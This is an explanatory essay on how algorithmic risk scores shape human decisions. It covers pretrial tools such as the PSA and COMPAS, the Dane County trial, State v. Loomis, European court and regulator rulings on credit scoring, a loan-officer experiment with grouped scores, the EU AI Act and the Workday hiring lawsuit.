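The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a points system that dozens of American jurisdictions give to judges. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, paid for its development, and Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research helps courts adopt it. According to the latter's guide, *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), the tool uses nine facts to predict whether a defendant will miss a court date, be arrested again, or be arrested again for a violent crime. One is the defendant's age, and the rest concern the charge and the criminal record. The tool does not use race or gender. A lecture by Imai (2024), *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, sets out the points.

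| Fact about the defendant | Missed court date | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current charge is violent | – | – | 2 (3 if aged 20 or under) |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier conviction | 1 | 1 (2 if both a misdemeanour and a felony) | 1 |
| Earlier violent conviction | – | 1 (2 if three or more) | 1 (2 if three or more) |
| Earlier sentence to jail or prison | – | 2 | – |
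| Missed court in the past two years | 2 (4 if more than once) | 1 (2 if more than once) | – |
| Missed court longer ago | 1 | – | – |
| Aged 22 or under | – | 2 | – |

A fixed rule converts the first two totals into scores from 1 to 6. Four or more points in the last column trigger a violence flag.

In a hypothetical case, police arrest a 22-year-old for theft. He has another charge pending and one misdemeanour conviction, and he missed a court date last year. For the risk of missing court, he gets 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 points, which convert to a score of 4. For the risk of a new arrest, he gets 3 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 7 points, a score of 5. The last 2 of those points are for his age, and if he were 23 with the same record, his new-arrest score would be 4. His 2 points for violence are too few to trigger the violence flag.

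These scores are graded, but they are not probabilities. A judge who sees a 5 knows the risk is higher than at 4, but not whether it is 30% or 60%. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (2022) advises courts to express the scores as a likelihood of success, meaning that the defendant returns to court and avoids arrest. It also advises them to validate the tool locally, before using it if possible and otherwise after a year.

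Each jurisdiction then uses its own matrix to turn the scores into a recommendation. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the matrix recommended a signature bond (release on a signed promise to return), a small amount of cash bail or a large amount. The points are the same everywhere, but the matrix also reflects local law, resources and values. Two counties could therefore give the 22-year-old the same scores, and one could recommend text-message reminders while the other recommended cash bail.

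Much of the policy choice is made in this matrix. Local officials set the decision threshold when they draw the line between a signature bond and cash bail. The developers had already made other choices, such as which outcomes to predict and whether to count youth as a risk. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *High-Fidelity Implementation of the Public Safety Assessment* calls for a policy team from government and the community to oversee the tool's use. Under the organisation's 2022 requirements, a matrix should also never include detention or financial conditions. Dane County's 2017 matrix would not have met that standard.

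The judge receives the risk scores and the recommendation in one report, along with the facts used to calculate the scores. She can check the arithmetic and disagree with the matrix, but the recommendation she sees is still close to a yes or no.

### The Dane County trial

Dane County's Community Justice Council decided in 2017 to introduce the PSA and test it at the same time. Until the end of 2019, a computer calculated the assessment for each eligible case, but the court commissioner who held the first hearing received it only if a particular digit of the case number was even. The lawyers on both sides received it in the same cases, so the trial measured its effect on the whole hearing, including their arguments.

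Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in a paper with the same title as Imai's lecture, analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. The table compares the commissioners' decisions with the PSA's recommendations, including those the commissioners did not see.

| Commissioner's decision | PSA's recommendation | PSA withheld | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
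| Cash bail | Cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Commissioners' agreement with the PSA's recommendations rose from about 70% to 75.5%. When they disagreed, it was usually because the PSA recommended cash bail and they thought a signature bond was enough.

Agreement doesn't show whether decisions improved, so the researchers counted two kinds of error. A miss was a signature bond followed by misconduct, and a false alarm was cash bail for someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond. Nobody can observe false alarms directly, but random assignment makes it possible to estimate how their number differs between the groups. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants. Without the PSA, 700 get signature bonds and 560 of them avoid arrest, which leaves 140 misses. With it, 680 get signature bonds and 550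 avoid arrest, which leaves 130 misses. The number who would avoid arrest if everyone had a signature bond should be about the same in both groups, so 10 fewer successful releases mean about 10 more false alarms. These offset the 10 fewer misses, and the total number of errors stays about the same.

Similarly, showing the PSA in the real trial made no statistically significant difference to the error rate for missed court dates, new arrests or new violent arrests. The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the county had followed the PSA automatically. The trial had no group in which this was done, so they could only calculate a range of possible results, but the range still showed more needless cash bail than under the commissioners.

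How much this matters depends on how bad a false alarm is relative to a miss. In a fuller preprint of the paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found that for new violent arrests, the commissioners' own decisions were clearly preferable if a false alarm was at least 0.35 times as bad as a miss. For missed court dates, a false alarm had to be at least 1.63 times as bad. Below those ratios the results were ambiguous, and they did not clearly favour the PSA at any ratio from 0.01 to 100.

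The team also asked Llama 3, an open language model, to decide the same cases, and it too would have imposed more needless bail than the commissioners did. This is weak evidence about language models in 2026 because Llama 3 is old and received only the facts that go into the PSA, while the commissioners could also read the police affidavit and hear from the lawyers.

These analyses used interim data from about 40% of the cases in the trial. The final results appear in Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. Commissioners responded to the scores. Among defendants with a new-arrest score of 5, 45% received signature bonds when the commissioner saw the PSA, compared with 58% when it was withheld. More use of cash bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference. But 28% of defendants in the PSA group were arrested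 again, compared with 27% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change either.

Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations and call both guesses. One is that the PSA did not separate high-risk from low-risk defendants well in Dane County, where people with quite different scores missed court at similar rates. The other is that bail made little difference to how defendants behaved. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on low cash bail. If that is right, even a perfect risk score could not have prevented much crime by improving these decisions.

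The second explanation points to a general limit of risk scores. Two defendants might each have a 40% chance of arrest on a signature bond. If bail would cut one defendant's risk to 10% and the other's to 38%, only the first is a good candidate for it, but their scores are identical. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) proposes assessing tools by what would happen under each possible decision. It distinguishes people who would behave well with or without bail, those who would offend with or without it, those whom bail would deter, and those whom it would make worse. The researchers have not built a score that does this, which would need the same kind of causal estimates that make treatment rankings difficult in medicine.

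The same study has data from a similar trial in Utah, with 9,855 first arrests. Judges there made the first decision from documents, without a hearing or any argument from lawyers. They were much harsher than the PSA. When it recommended release without bail, they imposed cash bail in about 80% of cases if they had not seen the recommendation and 72% if they had. The PSA had seemed harsh compared with Dane County's commissioners, so whether it seems "too harsh" or "too soft" depends on the court and its matrix.

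The Dane County trial shows that a court can adopt the PSA and change its decisions without seeing any benefit. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (2021) says that the tool can improve the accuracy of predictions, which may be true in some places. Dyevre (2026) reviews research on pretrial, sentencing and parole decisions in *Man and Machine* and concludes that such tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions so far.

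### How a score changes what people care about

A risk estimate can also affect a decision by making risk seem more important. Green and Chen (2021) tested this on 2,140 members of the public in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*. Some decided whether to release defendants before trial, and others decided whether to grant government loans for home improvements. Both decisions require weighing risk against other considerations, such as the defendant's liberty or the applicant's need for a better home.

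In the bail task, people who saw a risk assessment gave more weight to perceived risk when deciding whether to detain a defendant. This widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9%. In the loan task, the assessment made people more cautious in general, which reduced lending by 8.3%. These shifts offset the benefits of more accurate predictions. If officials responded the same way, adopting a prediction tool would change a government's bail or lending policy without anyone voting on it.

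Risk scores may influence judges less than they influence the public. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2022) studied felony sentencing in Virginia after the state introduced risk scores. Defendants with high scores got longer sentences than before and those with low scores got shorter ones, but the study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges continued to be lenient with young defendants, who scored high partly because of their age, since courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. The scores don't account for that aim, so these judges would appear to be making mistakes if they were assessed only on the accuracy of their predictions.

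### When a recommendation makes a mistake more costly

A recommendation can also change a judge's incentives. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model a decision-maker who suffers an extra penalty for being wrong after rejecting the tool's recommendation. For example, a judge who releases a defendant against a recommendation to detain may face more criticism if the defendant commits a crime than she would have if the tool had recommended release.

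In the model, the penalty changes the judge's decision threshold. Suppose she normally loses 4 units for a needless detention and 6 for a release that goes wrong. She should then detain anyone whose risk is above 4/(4 + 6), or 40%. Now suppose she also faces a penalty of 6 for a bad release against advice and 2 for a needless detention against advice.

| Recommendation | Cost of needless detention | Cost of a bad release | Judge's threshold |
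|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 6 | 40% |
| Detain | 4 | 12 | 25% |
| Release | 6 | 6 | 50% |

Suppose a judge puts a defendant's risk at 30% after considering everything she knows, including what the recommendation implies about him. She should release him, and she would if there were no penalty. But if the tool recommended detention, she detains him to protect herself. The penalty doesn't change how detention or release affects the defendant and the public, so it has made her decision worse.

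The penalties are unequal in the example because needless detentions are hard to detect. A crime by a released defendant may make the news, but nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have committed one. McLaughlin and Spiess show that when judges defer too much to advice to detain, the tool should generally give that advice less often. They also prove that in some circumstances giving any recommendation leads to worse decisions than giving none, even though the recommendation contains useful information.

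If the judge already sees a probability, the model implies that removing the explicit recommendation would improve her decisions, because it adds pressure and no information. But a high score can be an implicit recommendation. In one version of the model, the penalty grows with the score. If we multiply the penalty of 6 for a bad release by the score and ignore the smaller penalty, a defendant with a 50% score adds a penalty of 3 if his release goes badly, and the judge's threshold is 4/(4 + 9), or 31%. With a 90% score, it is 26%. The threshold with the explicit recommendation would be 25% in both cases, so removing the recommendation reduces the distortion at 50% but hardly changes it at 90%.

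McLaughlin and Spiess therefore suggest that a tool could withhold middling scores, which are least useful for deciding what to do. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that commissioners in Dane County should see the PSA only when both numerical scores were relatively high and the defendant had a flag for violence. That rule would have cut the error rate for new arrests by only about one percentage point.

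The model is a theory about incentives and does not measure the size of the penalties. McLaughlin and Spiess cite work by Albright that isolated the effect of recommendations on bail decisions and found that they changed how judges weighed risk. The Dane County trial can't separate this effect from the effect of the scores, because commissioners received the scores and the recommendation together. A trial that gave some judges only the scores could separate the two.

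### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial risk assessment that American courts and prisons use. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an analysis of the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, 45% of Black defendants received a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 48% of white defendants received a low score, compared with 28% of Black defendants.

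Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that a score meant much the same for both groups. Among defendants with medium or high scores, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. Both sets of figures were correct and came from the same data.

For example, suppose a tool gives each defendant either a 60% or a 20% chance of rearrest, and it is perfectly calibrated in two groups of 100 people. In group A, 50 people are rearrested, and in group B, 30 are.

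| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Given 60% | 75 people, 45 rearrested | 25 people, 15 rearrested |
| Given 20% | 25 people, 5 rearrested | 75 people, 15 rearrested |
| High score among those not rearrested | 30 of 50 (60%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
| Low score among those rearrested | 5 of 50 (10%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

A score of 60% is accurate for both groups, but a harmless person in group A is about four times as likely to receive it as a harmless person in group B. This happens because group A has more people at high risk, so a calibrated tool has to give high scores to more people in that group.

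Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, derived the relationship behind this result. Write p for the share of a group who are rearrested, v for the share of its high scorers who are rearrested, and m for the share of its rearrested members who had low scores. Then:

share of harmless people with high scores = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

For group A, this is 1 × 0.67 × 0.9, or 60%. If two groups have the same v and m but different base rates p, the left-hand side must differ unless the tool predicts perfectly, in which case v is 1 and the left-hand side is zero for both groups. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for graded scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*.

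The case for calibration is that a judge needs a score to mean the same thing for everyone. Suppose a developer adjusted the labels so that, in both groups, 20% of people who would not be rearrested and 70% of those who would were called high risk. In group A, 35 of the 45 people with the label would be rearrested (78%), compared with 21 of 35 in group B (60%). The judge would then need to know a defendant's group to interpret the label, and if she treated everyone with the label alike, she would apply different standards of risk to the two groups.

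Critics answer that calibration does not help a harmless defendant in group A, who is more likely to go to jail because people with similar records are often rearrested. The records may also be biased, since they count arrests, not crimes. If 60 people in each group commit a crime, and the police arrest 50 of those in group A but only 30 in group B, the whole difference in base rates comes from policing. The tool can then be perfectly calibrated for arrests while wrongly implying that group A commits more crime. Leaving race out of the inputs does not solve this. The PSA doesn't use race, but Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following it automatically would have produced an especially large share of needless bail orders among non-white defendants.

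No redesign of the score can satisfy both sides while base rates differ and predictions are imperfect. But a county can use its matrix to reduce the harm from errors. If a high score leads to a text-message reminder, a false alarm does the defendant almost no harm. If it leads to cash bail that he can't pay, he may lose his job, and the difference in error rates becomes a serious injustice.

### *State v. Loomis* and the value of warnings

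The leading American case on what a judge may do with a risk score concerns sentencing, not bail. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he had driven the car in a shooting, which he denied. Before sentencing, the judge read a report with COMPAS charts that rated him a high risk. The judge mentioned the assessment, refused probation and sentenced him to six years in prison, followed by supervision.

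Loomis argued that using the score at his sentencing violated his right to due process. He said that he could not challenge its accuracy because the company kept its formula secret, that it described groups instead of him, and that it took account of his sex. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected these arguments in *State v. Loomis* (2016), reasoning that he could check the answers and records used in the assessment and that the sentencing judge had other grounds for the sentence.

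The court did set limits. A judge may consider a COMPAS score when deciding whether an offender could safely serve a sentence in the community, or which conditions of supervision to impose. She may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether supervision would be safe. She must also give reasons, apart from the score, that support the sentence. Any report that contains a score has to warn her that:

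- the company treats its method as a trade secret and does not disclose how it weighs the factors
- the score rests on data about groups and cannot identify a particular person as high risk
- nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population
- some studies have questioned whether it rates too many minority offenders as high risk
- its makers designed it for decisions by prison and probation services, not for sentencing

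A judge can read all five warnings and still sentence exactly as before. A 2017 *Harvard Law Review* comment argued that the warnings give judges no indication of how strong the criticisms are and no way to evaluate the tool. A judge who reads that some studies have questioned the scores still doesn't know whether to treat a high score as medium or ignore it. Judges can also easily meet the duty to give independent reasons, because a criminal file nearly always contains some. The judge in Loomis's case later said that he would have passed the same sentence without COMPAS.

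A more useful warning would contain numbers, such as "of 200 Wisconsin defendants with this score, 90 reoffended within two years". Mock jurors in Bernstein's radiology experiment responded to a specific error rate, so judges might too. Even the present warnings help legally, because the defence can cite them and they make the judge state her reasons on the record, where a higher court can examine them.

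Ben Green makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He argues that people are mostly unable to do the checking such policies expect of them, and that the policies lend legitimacy to flawed tools. He thinks an agency should have to show that a tool is suitable, and that human oversight of it works, before using it. On this view, the *Loomis* warnings wrongly put the burden on the judge, who has to discount a score whose formula she can't see, without requiring the agency that bought the tool to prove anything.

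The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case in 2017, and it is unclear whether any higher court had revisited the ruling by late 2026. Under the Loomis ruling, the score is information and the sentence is the judge's own decision. European law does not always accept this distinction for credit scores. The ruling also lets the formula stay secret. NAPSA, the American association of pretrial services agencies, recommends that courts instead use transparent, non-profit and locally validated tools.

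The PSA meets the first two of these conditions. A defence lawyer can recalculate the score from the published points and show the judge, for example, that a missed court date belongs to another man with the same name. But an accurate total does not show that the points predict anything locally, or that the matrix sets reasonable cutoffs. Those questions are for the county to answer. *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019) says that Dane County planned to supply the PSA in all eligible cases from January 2020, four years before the final report found no benefit. The Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* reports that finding and still describes the PSA as a tool that the county uses and that commissioners are free to disregard. Only the county can explain why it still supplies the recommendations, though each commissioner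 can explain why they followed or rejected one.

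## Credit scores and applicant rankings supplied by another company

Dane County chose its own matrix and can be asked to defend it. But a bank that refuses a loan because of a credit score usually gets the score from another company, which may keep its method secret. The bank can say that it relied on the score, and the company can say that the bank made the decision. European courts have ruled on which of them an applicant can hold accountable. American courts face a similar question about software that ranks job applicants.

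### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells businesses scores that predict how likely a person is to do something, such as repay a loan, based on how people with similar characteristics have behaved. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but would not reveal which facts it had used or how it had weighted them, because it considered these trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

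OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse, which sided with SCHUFA, and then went to court. The German court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) to interpret Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). This article gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions made solely by automated means. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU set out three conditions and found that a score like SCHUFA's met them all:

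1. There has to be a decision. The court read this word broadly enough to cover the calculation of a probability.
2. The decision has to rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's computers produced the score.
3. The decision has to have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree. According to the German court, banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low.

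The CJEU held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates someone's probability of repaying, if the recipient "draws strongly" on that probability to grant, refuse or end a contract. On this reading, the agency still makes an automated decision even if a bank employee signs the refusal, as long as the score largely determines the outcome.

The court wanted to close a gap in protection. People subject to an automated decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" from whoever made it. If only the bank counted as making a decision, OQ could demand that information only from the bank, which generally doesn't know how SCHUFA produced the score. SCHUFA, which does know, would not have to explain anything.

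The GDPR bans automated decisions of this kind unless they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring, and the German court seriously doubted that it did. The CJEU did not find that OQ's score was inaccurate or that the lender should have given her the loan.

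### How much reliance is enough

The phrase "draws strongly" has no numerical threshold. In *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, Boardman and Lölfing point out that a score would fall outside Article 22 if lenders gave significant weight to other factors. They add that credit agencies typically tell lenders in their contracts not to decide on the score alone. They therefore consider the court's premise questionable and expect the judgment to be hard to apply.

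Suppose bank A refuses 98 of every 100 applicants whose score is below its cut-off. Bank B's staff also check income and savings, and they refuse 60 of every 100 such applicants. If SCHUFA sends both banks the same score for the same person, SCHUFA has probably made an automated decision in the first case but may not have made one in the second. Its legal duties therefore depend on how each bank uses the score internally, which SCHUFA may be unable to observe.

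Refusal rates are also an imperfect measure of how much a bank relies on a score. Dane County's commissioners agreed with the PSA in about 70% of cases where they had not seen its recommendation. Bank A might likewise have refused most of the same people without the score, because they had low incomes or unpaid bills. To measure the score's influence, a regulator would need to compare decisions on similar applicants made with and without it. Few banks are likely to have run such a trial.

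### The right to an explanation

In February 2025, the CJEU ruled on what a person can learn about an automated decision. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her a poor risk. The agency told her that it had given some of her social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested that her credit was good, but the phone company had received the opposite assessment. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not explained enough, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling.

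In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that the GDPR gives people in CK's position a right to an explanation of the procedure and the result. The agency has to say in plain language which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step in the calculation is enough, because most people could not understand either. The court suggested that telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough. To give an invented example, the agency could write, "If you had lived at your current address for two years instead of three months, your score would have been high enough."

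An agency can still invoke trade secrets, but it must now show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides what to disclose by weighing the agency's interest in secrecy against the applicant's right to know. In *State v. Loomis*, by contrast, the judge could use a score whose formula stayed secret.

This kind of explanation helps an applicant correct an error or improve a score, but it does not show whether the score is calibrated. Only the agency and its customers have the repayment records needed to check this.

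### The KSV1870 order and the German fines

In September 2025, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), applied both rulings to a man who had tried to buy electricity and gas from the supplier Unsere Wasserkraft. Within a minute, he received an email welcoming him as a customer and another rejecting him because of his credit rating. The supplier's system had requested his RiskIndicator score from the credit agency KSV1870. The score represents a probability of payment problems, and higher values mean higher risk. The man said his score was 403. A later letter from the supplier suggests that it automatically rejected anyone with a score of 400 or more.

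KSV1870 argued, as SCHUFA had, that it only gave a recommendation and that the supplier made the decision. The authority found that both companies had made automated decisions. It noted that nobody could have checked an application, queried a database, reached a decision and written an email in one minute.

The authority then held that the supplier's automatic rejection was lawful but KSV1870's score was not. It found that the rejection was necessary for deciding whether to enter into a contract. The supplier received between 6,000 and 10,000 applications a month. Even at 30 minutes each, checking 6,000 by hand would take 3,000 hours a month, the work of about 18 full-time employees. KSV1870 could not use the contract exception because it had no contract with the man and was not negotiating one. He had not consented to the scoring either, and no law authorised it.

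The authority's calculation assumes that staff would have to check every application, but they could check just the rejections instead. If the supplier rejected one applicant in ten, checking those rejections would take 300 hours a month, the work of about two employees. The authority thought it was enough that the man could object afterwards. When he did, KSV1870 recalculated and lowered his score, and the supplier offered him a different tariff. By then he had signed a more expensive contract elsewhere.

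The authority ordered both companies to explain within four weeks which data and statistical principles had produced the score, and how much each piece of data mattered. It also banned KSV1870 from scoring the man for automated decisions without his consent. noyb (2025), the privacy organisation that represented him, called the order a win, but the ban covers only him. The order also leaves him with a practical problem, because the supplier may still automate its decision but no longer gets the score it used to make it.

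German regulators have also penalised companies that use scores. On 30 September 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for not properly explaining its automated rejections of credit card applications. According to datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog, the company had sent applicants boilerplate. The IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision-making* reports that Berlin's authority fined a bank €300,000 for a similar failure. A lender that buys a score therefore needs a contract that requires the agency to supply the explanation.

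### SCHUFA's points system

SCHUFA introduced a new score on 17 March 2026. It uses 12 criteria instead of about 250 and gives a total from 0 to 999 points instead of a percentage, according to Huertas in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. People can see their data and score in a free account and recalculate the score themselves. SCHUFA describes the change as voluntary, but Huertas, a lawyer at PwC Legal, thinks the CJEU's rulings left it little choice.

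SCHUFA gives a person with no record of missed payments 264 points for that criterion. Someone who has just settled a recorded debt gets 100, rising to 135 after a year and 152 after two. This person can calculate that the debt lowers their score by 164 points now and will still lower it by 112 in two years. People with an unsettled recorded debt get no score at all. SCHUFA also counts all credit enquiries within 28 days as one, so people no longer lose points for comparing several offers.

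The new format is easier to explain but less informative about risk. Like a PSA score, a total of 850 points is not a probability, and readers can infer little about risk from it until someone publishes how often people with that total repay. SCHUFA warns that the two scales are not comparable, so an old score of 98.5% does not become 985 points. It sorts the totals into classes that match lenders' risk categories. SCHUFA says that 83% of people stay in the same class under the new system, 9% move up and 8% move down. These figures measure how much the new score agrees with the old one, not how accurate either is. SCHUFA also says that customers' tests confirmed the new score's accuracy.

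An applicant also needs to know the lender's cut-off to understand a refusal, and the points don't show it. Many applicants will not have the new score for some time. About a quarter of the companies that used SCHUFA's older industry scores had switched by March 2026, and both systems will remain available until the end of 2028.

### Why fewer categories can improve loan decisions

A perfectly rational lender would never benefit from sorting scores into classes, because sorting discards information. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) tested whether real lending staff might benefit. They showed 149 American loan specialists, with an average of 12 years' experience, simplified versions of real applications. The researchers knew whether each borrower had repaid on time, and participants earned 10 cents for each correct decision to approve or deny a loan.

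The AI estimated each applicant's probability of repaying on time. Every participant made ten decisions under each of five conditions. In one they saw no AI output, in another they saw the probability, and in the other three they saw only whether the probability was above or below a cut-off of 30%, 50% or 70%.

| What participants saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 68% |
| AI's probability | 70% |
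| Above or below 30% | 69% |
| Above or below 50% | 74% |
| Above or below 70% | 67% |

Participants could have scored 66% by approving everyone and 82% by always following the AI. They scored highest with the 50% cut-off, and took about 7% less time per decision than with the full probability. They also scored four percentage points higher than with the probability, or about three after the researchers adjusted for which applications people had seen. With the other two cut-offs, they scored no better than with no AI.

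The cut-off helped because the specialists gave too much weight to their own reading of the application. The AI had already used everything they could see, so they should have approved every loan with a probability above 50%. Telling people only whether the probability is above 50% can bring them closer to this rule. Suppose a specialist averages her own estimate with the AI's and approves the loan if the result is above 50%. If she learns only that the AI's probability is above 50%, she assumes it is 80%, the average for loans above 50%.

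| Her own estimate | AI's probability | Her result if she sees it | Her result if she sees "above 50%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 55% | 47.5%, deny | 60%, approve |
| 40% | 95% | 67.5%, approve | 60%, approve |
| 10% | 95% | 52.5%, approve | 45%, deny |

She should approve all three loans. In the first row, the message leads her to the right decision because it groups a weak signal that she would have overruled with stronger ones that she would have followed. In the third row, it leads her to the wrong decision because she would have approved the loan only if she had seen the exact figure. Grouping therefore helps when cases like the first are more common than cases like the third, as they seem to have been in the experiment.

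A badly placed cut-off creates new errors. Suppose a loan specialist is told only that an applicant's probability of repaying is "above 30%", and applicants above that cut-off have an average probability of 70%. If her own estimate is 40%, she averages it with the 70%, arrives at 55% and approves the loan. If the applicant's actual probability was 35% and she had seen that number, she would have correctly denied the loan.

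Dreyfuss and Hoong show mathematically that, under certain conditions, the best cut-off is close to the decision threshold of someone who relies on the AI alone. That threshold was 50% in the experiment because correct approvals and correct denials paid the same. A bank that loses nine times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan would need a cut-off of 90%. Whoever groups the scores therefore has to know the lender's costs, and makes much of the lender's decision by choosing the cut-off.

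A credit agency that tells lending staff only whether an applicant is "above" or "below" a cutoff might help them decide more accurately. But it also gives them less to weigh, which makes it more likely that the agency has made the decision under the SCHUFA judgment. In the United States, the lender remains responsible. Dreyfuss and Hoong note that the underwriting systems of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from lenders, sort applications into categories such as "Approve/Eligible" and "Refer", but that a lender is still liable if it sells them a loan that breaks their rules, even if the system recommended approval.

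A developer's interests may also influence the grouping. Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability*, models a provider that shares the losses from errors with a decision-maker who can pay for a closer review. The provider does best by grouping scores by whether it wants a review. The same group can then contain cases that, without a review, the decision-maker should approve and others she should reject.

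The experiment has limits that matter for real lending. Its repayment records covered only people who had received loans, not those the lender had turned away. The specialists also had no information that the AI lacked, whereas a bank employee may have met the applicant. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in lending suggesting that complete trust in AI may not be the best strategy. Dreyfuss and Hoong cite a 2025 fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and others in which grouping the AI's scores did not improve on showing them in full. The skin-lesion study found that seven probabilities helped more than one, but its participants chose among seven diagnoses, while the loan specialists had only two options.

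### New duties under European law

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness or select job applicants as high-risk. It divides the duties between developers and deployers:

- Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers have to be able to interpret the output, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override a result.
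- Article 26 requires deployers to follow the developer's instructions, give the job of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and tell people when they use such a system to make or assist decisions about them.
- Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer if a decision based on the system's output significantly affects them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation has to cover the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

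Article 86 would avoid much of the argument over "draws strongly", because it also covers decisions in which a person played a real part. But the duty to explain a score falls on the bank, which the CJEU found generally lacks the information to do so. The Act partly addresses this by requiring developers to tell deployers how the system works and how accurate it is. The Act may not cover a simple points table, because its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people.

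These duties were due to start in August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, reports that an amending law has moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to credit and hiring systems. Article 86 belongs to a separate chapter on remedies, so the delay may not apply to it in the same way.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR to let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. The change would support the Austrian authority's conclusion about the energy supplier, but it would not obviously help KSV1870, which had no contract with the applicant. It is unclear whether the EU had adopted the change by October 2026.

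The new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. People injured by defective software will be able to claim compensation from its developer without proving negligence. Courts can order the developer to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the developer refuses. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, so it could help a patient harmed by a faulty diagnostic tool. Because it excludes purely financial loss and discrimination, someone who loses a loan or a job over a bad score will have to rely on other laws, such as the GDPR's right to compensation.

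### Ranked job applicants in the United States

US federal law has no general counterpart to Article 22. Job applicants who object to automated rankings have instead sued under older laws on discrimination and consumer reports.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applicants. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and that every employer rejected him. He says one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Workday replies, much as SCHUFA did, that its customers make the hiring decisions.

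In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court in California allowed part of the case to continue. It held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if, as Mobley alleges, they had delegated to it the traditional task of rejecting some applicants and advancing others. The court contrasted this with an ordinary tool, such as a spreadsheet, that an employer uses to apply its own criteria. It rejected Mobley's argument that Workday was an employment agency. In May 2025, the court let the age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over. Neither ruling found that the software discriminated against anyone. In 2024, the court had to assume that Mobley's factual claims were true because of the stage the case had reached.

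A ranked list can reject people without a rejection message. Suppose software ranks 400 applicants by predicted fit and the recruiter reads only the first 20 applications. If the 20th applicant scores 71% and the 21st scores 70%, the recruiter never reads the 21st application because of a one-point difference that is probably much smaller than the software's margin of error. As with defendants who stay in jail, nobody finds out how the 21st applicant would have done in the job.

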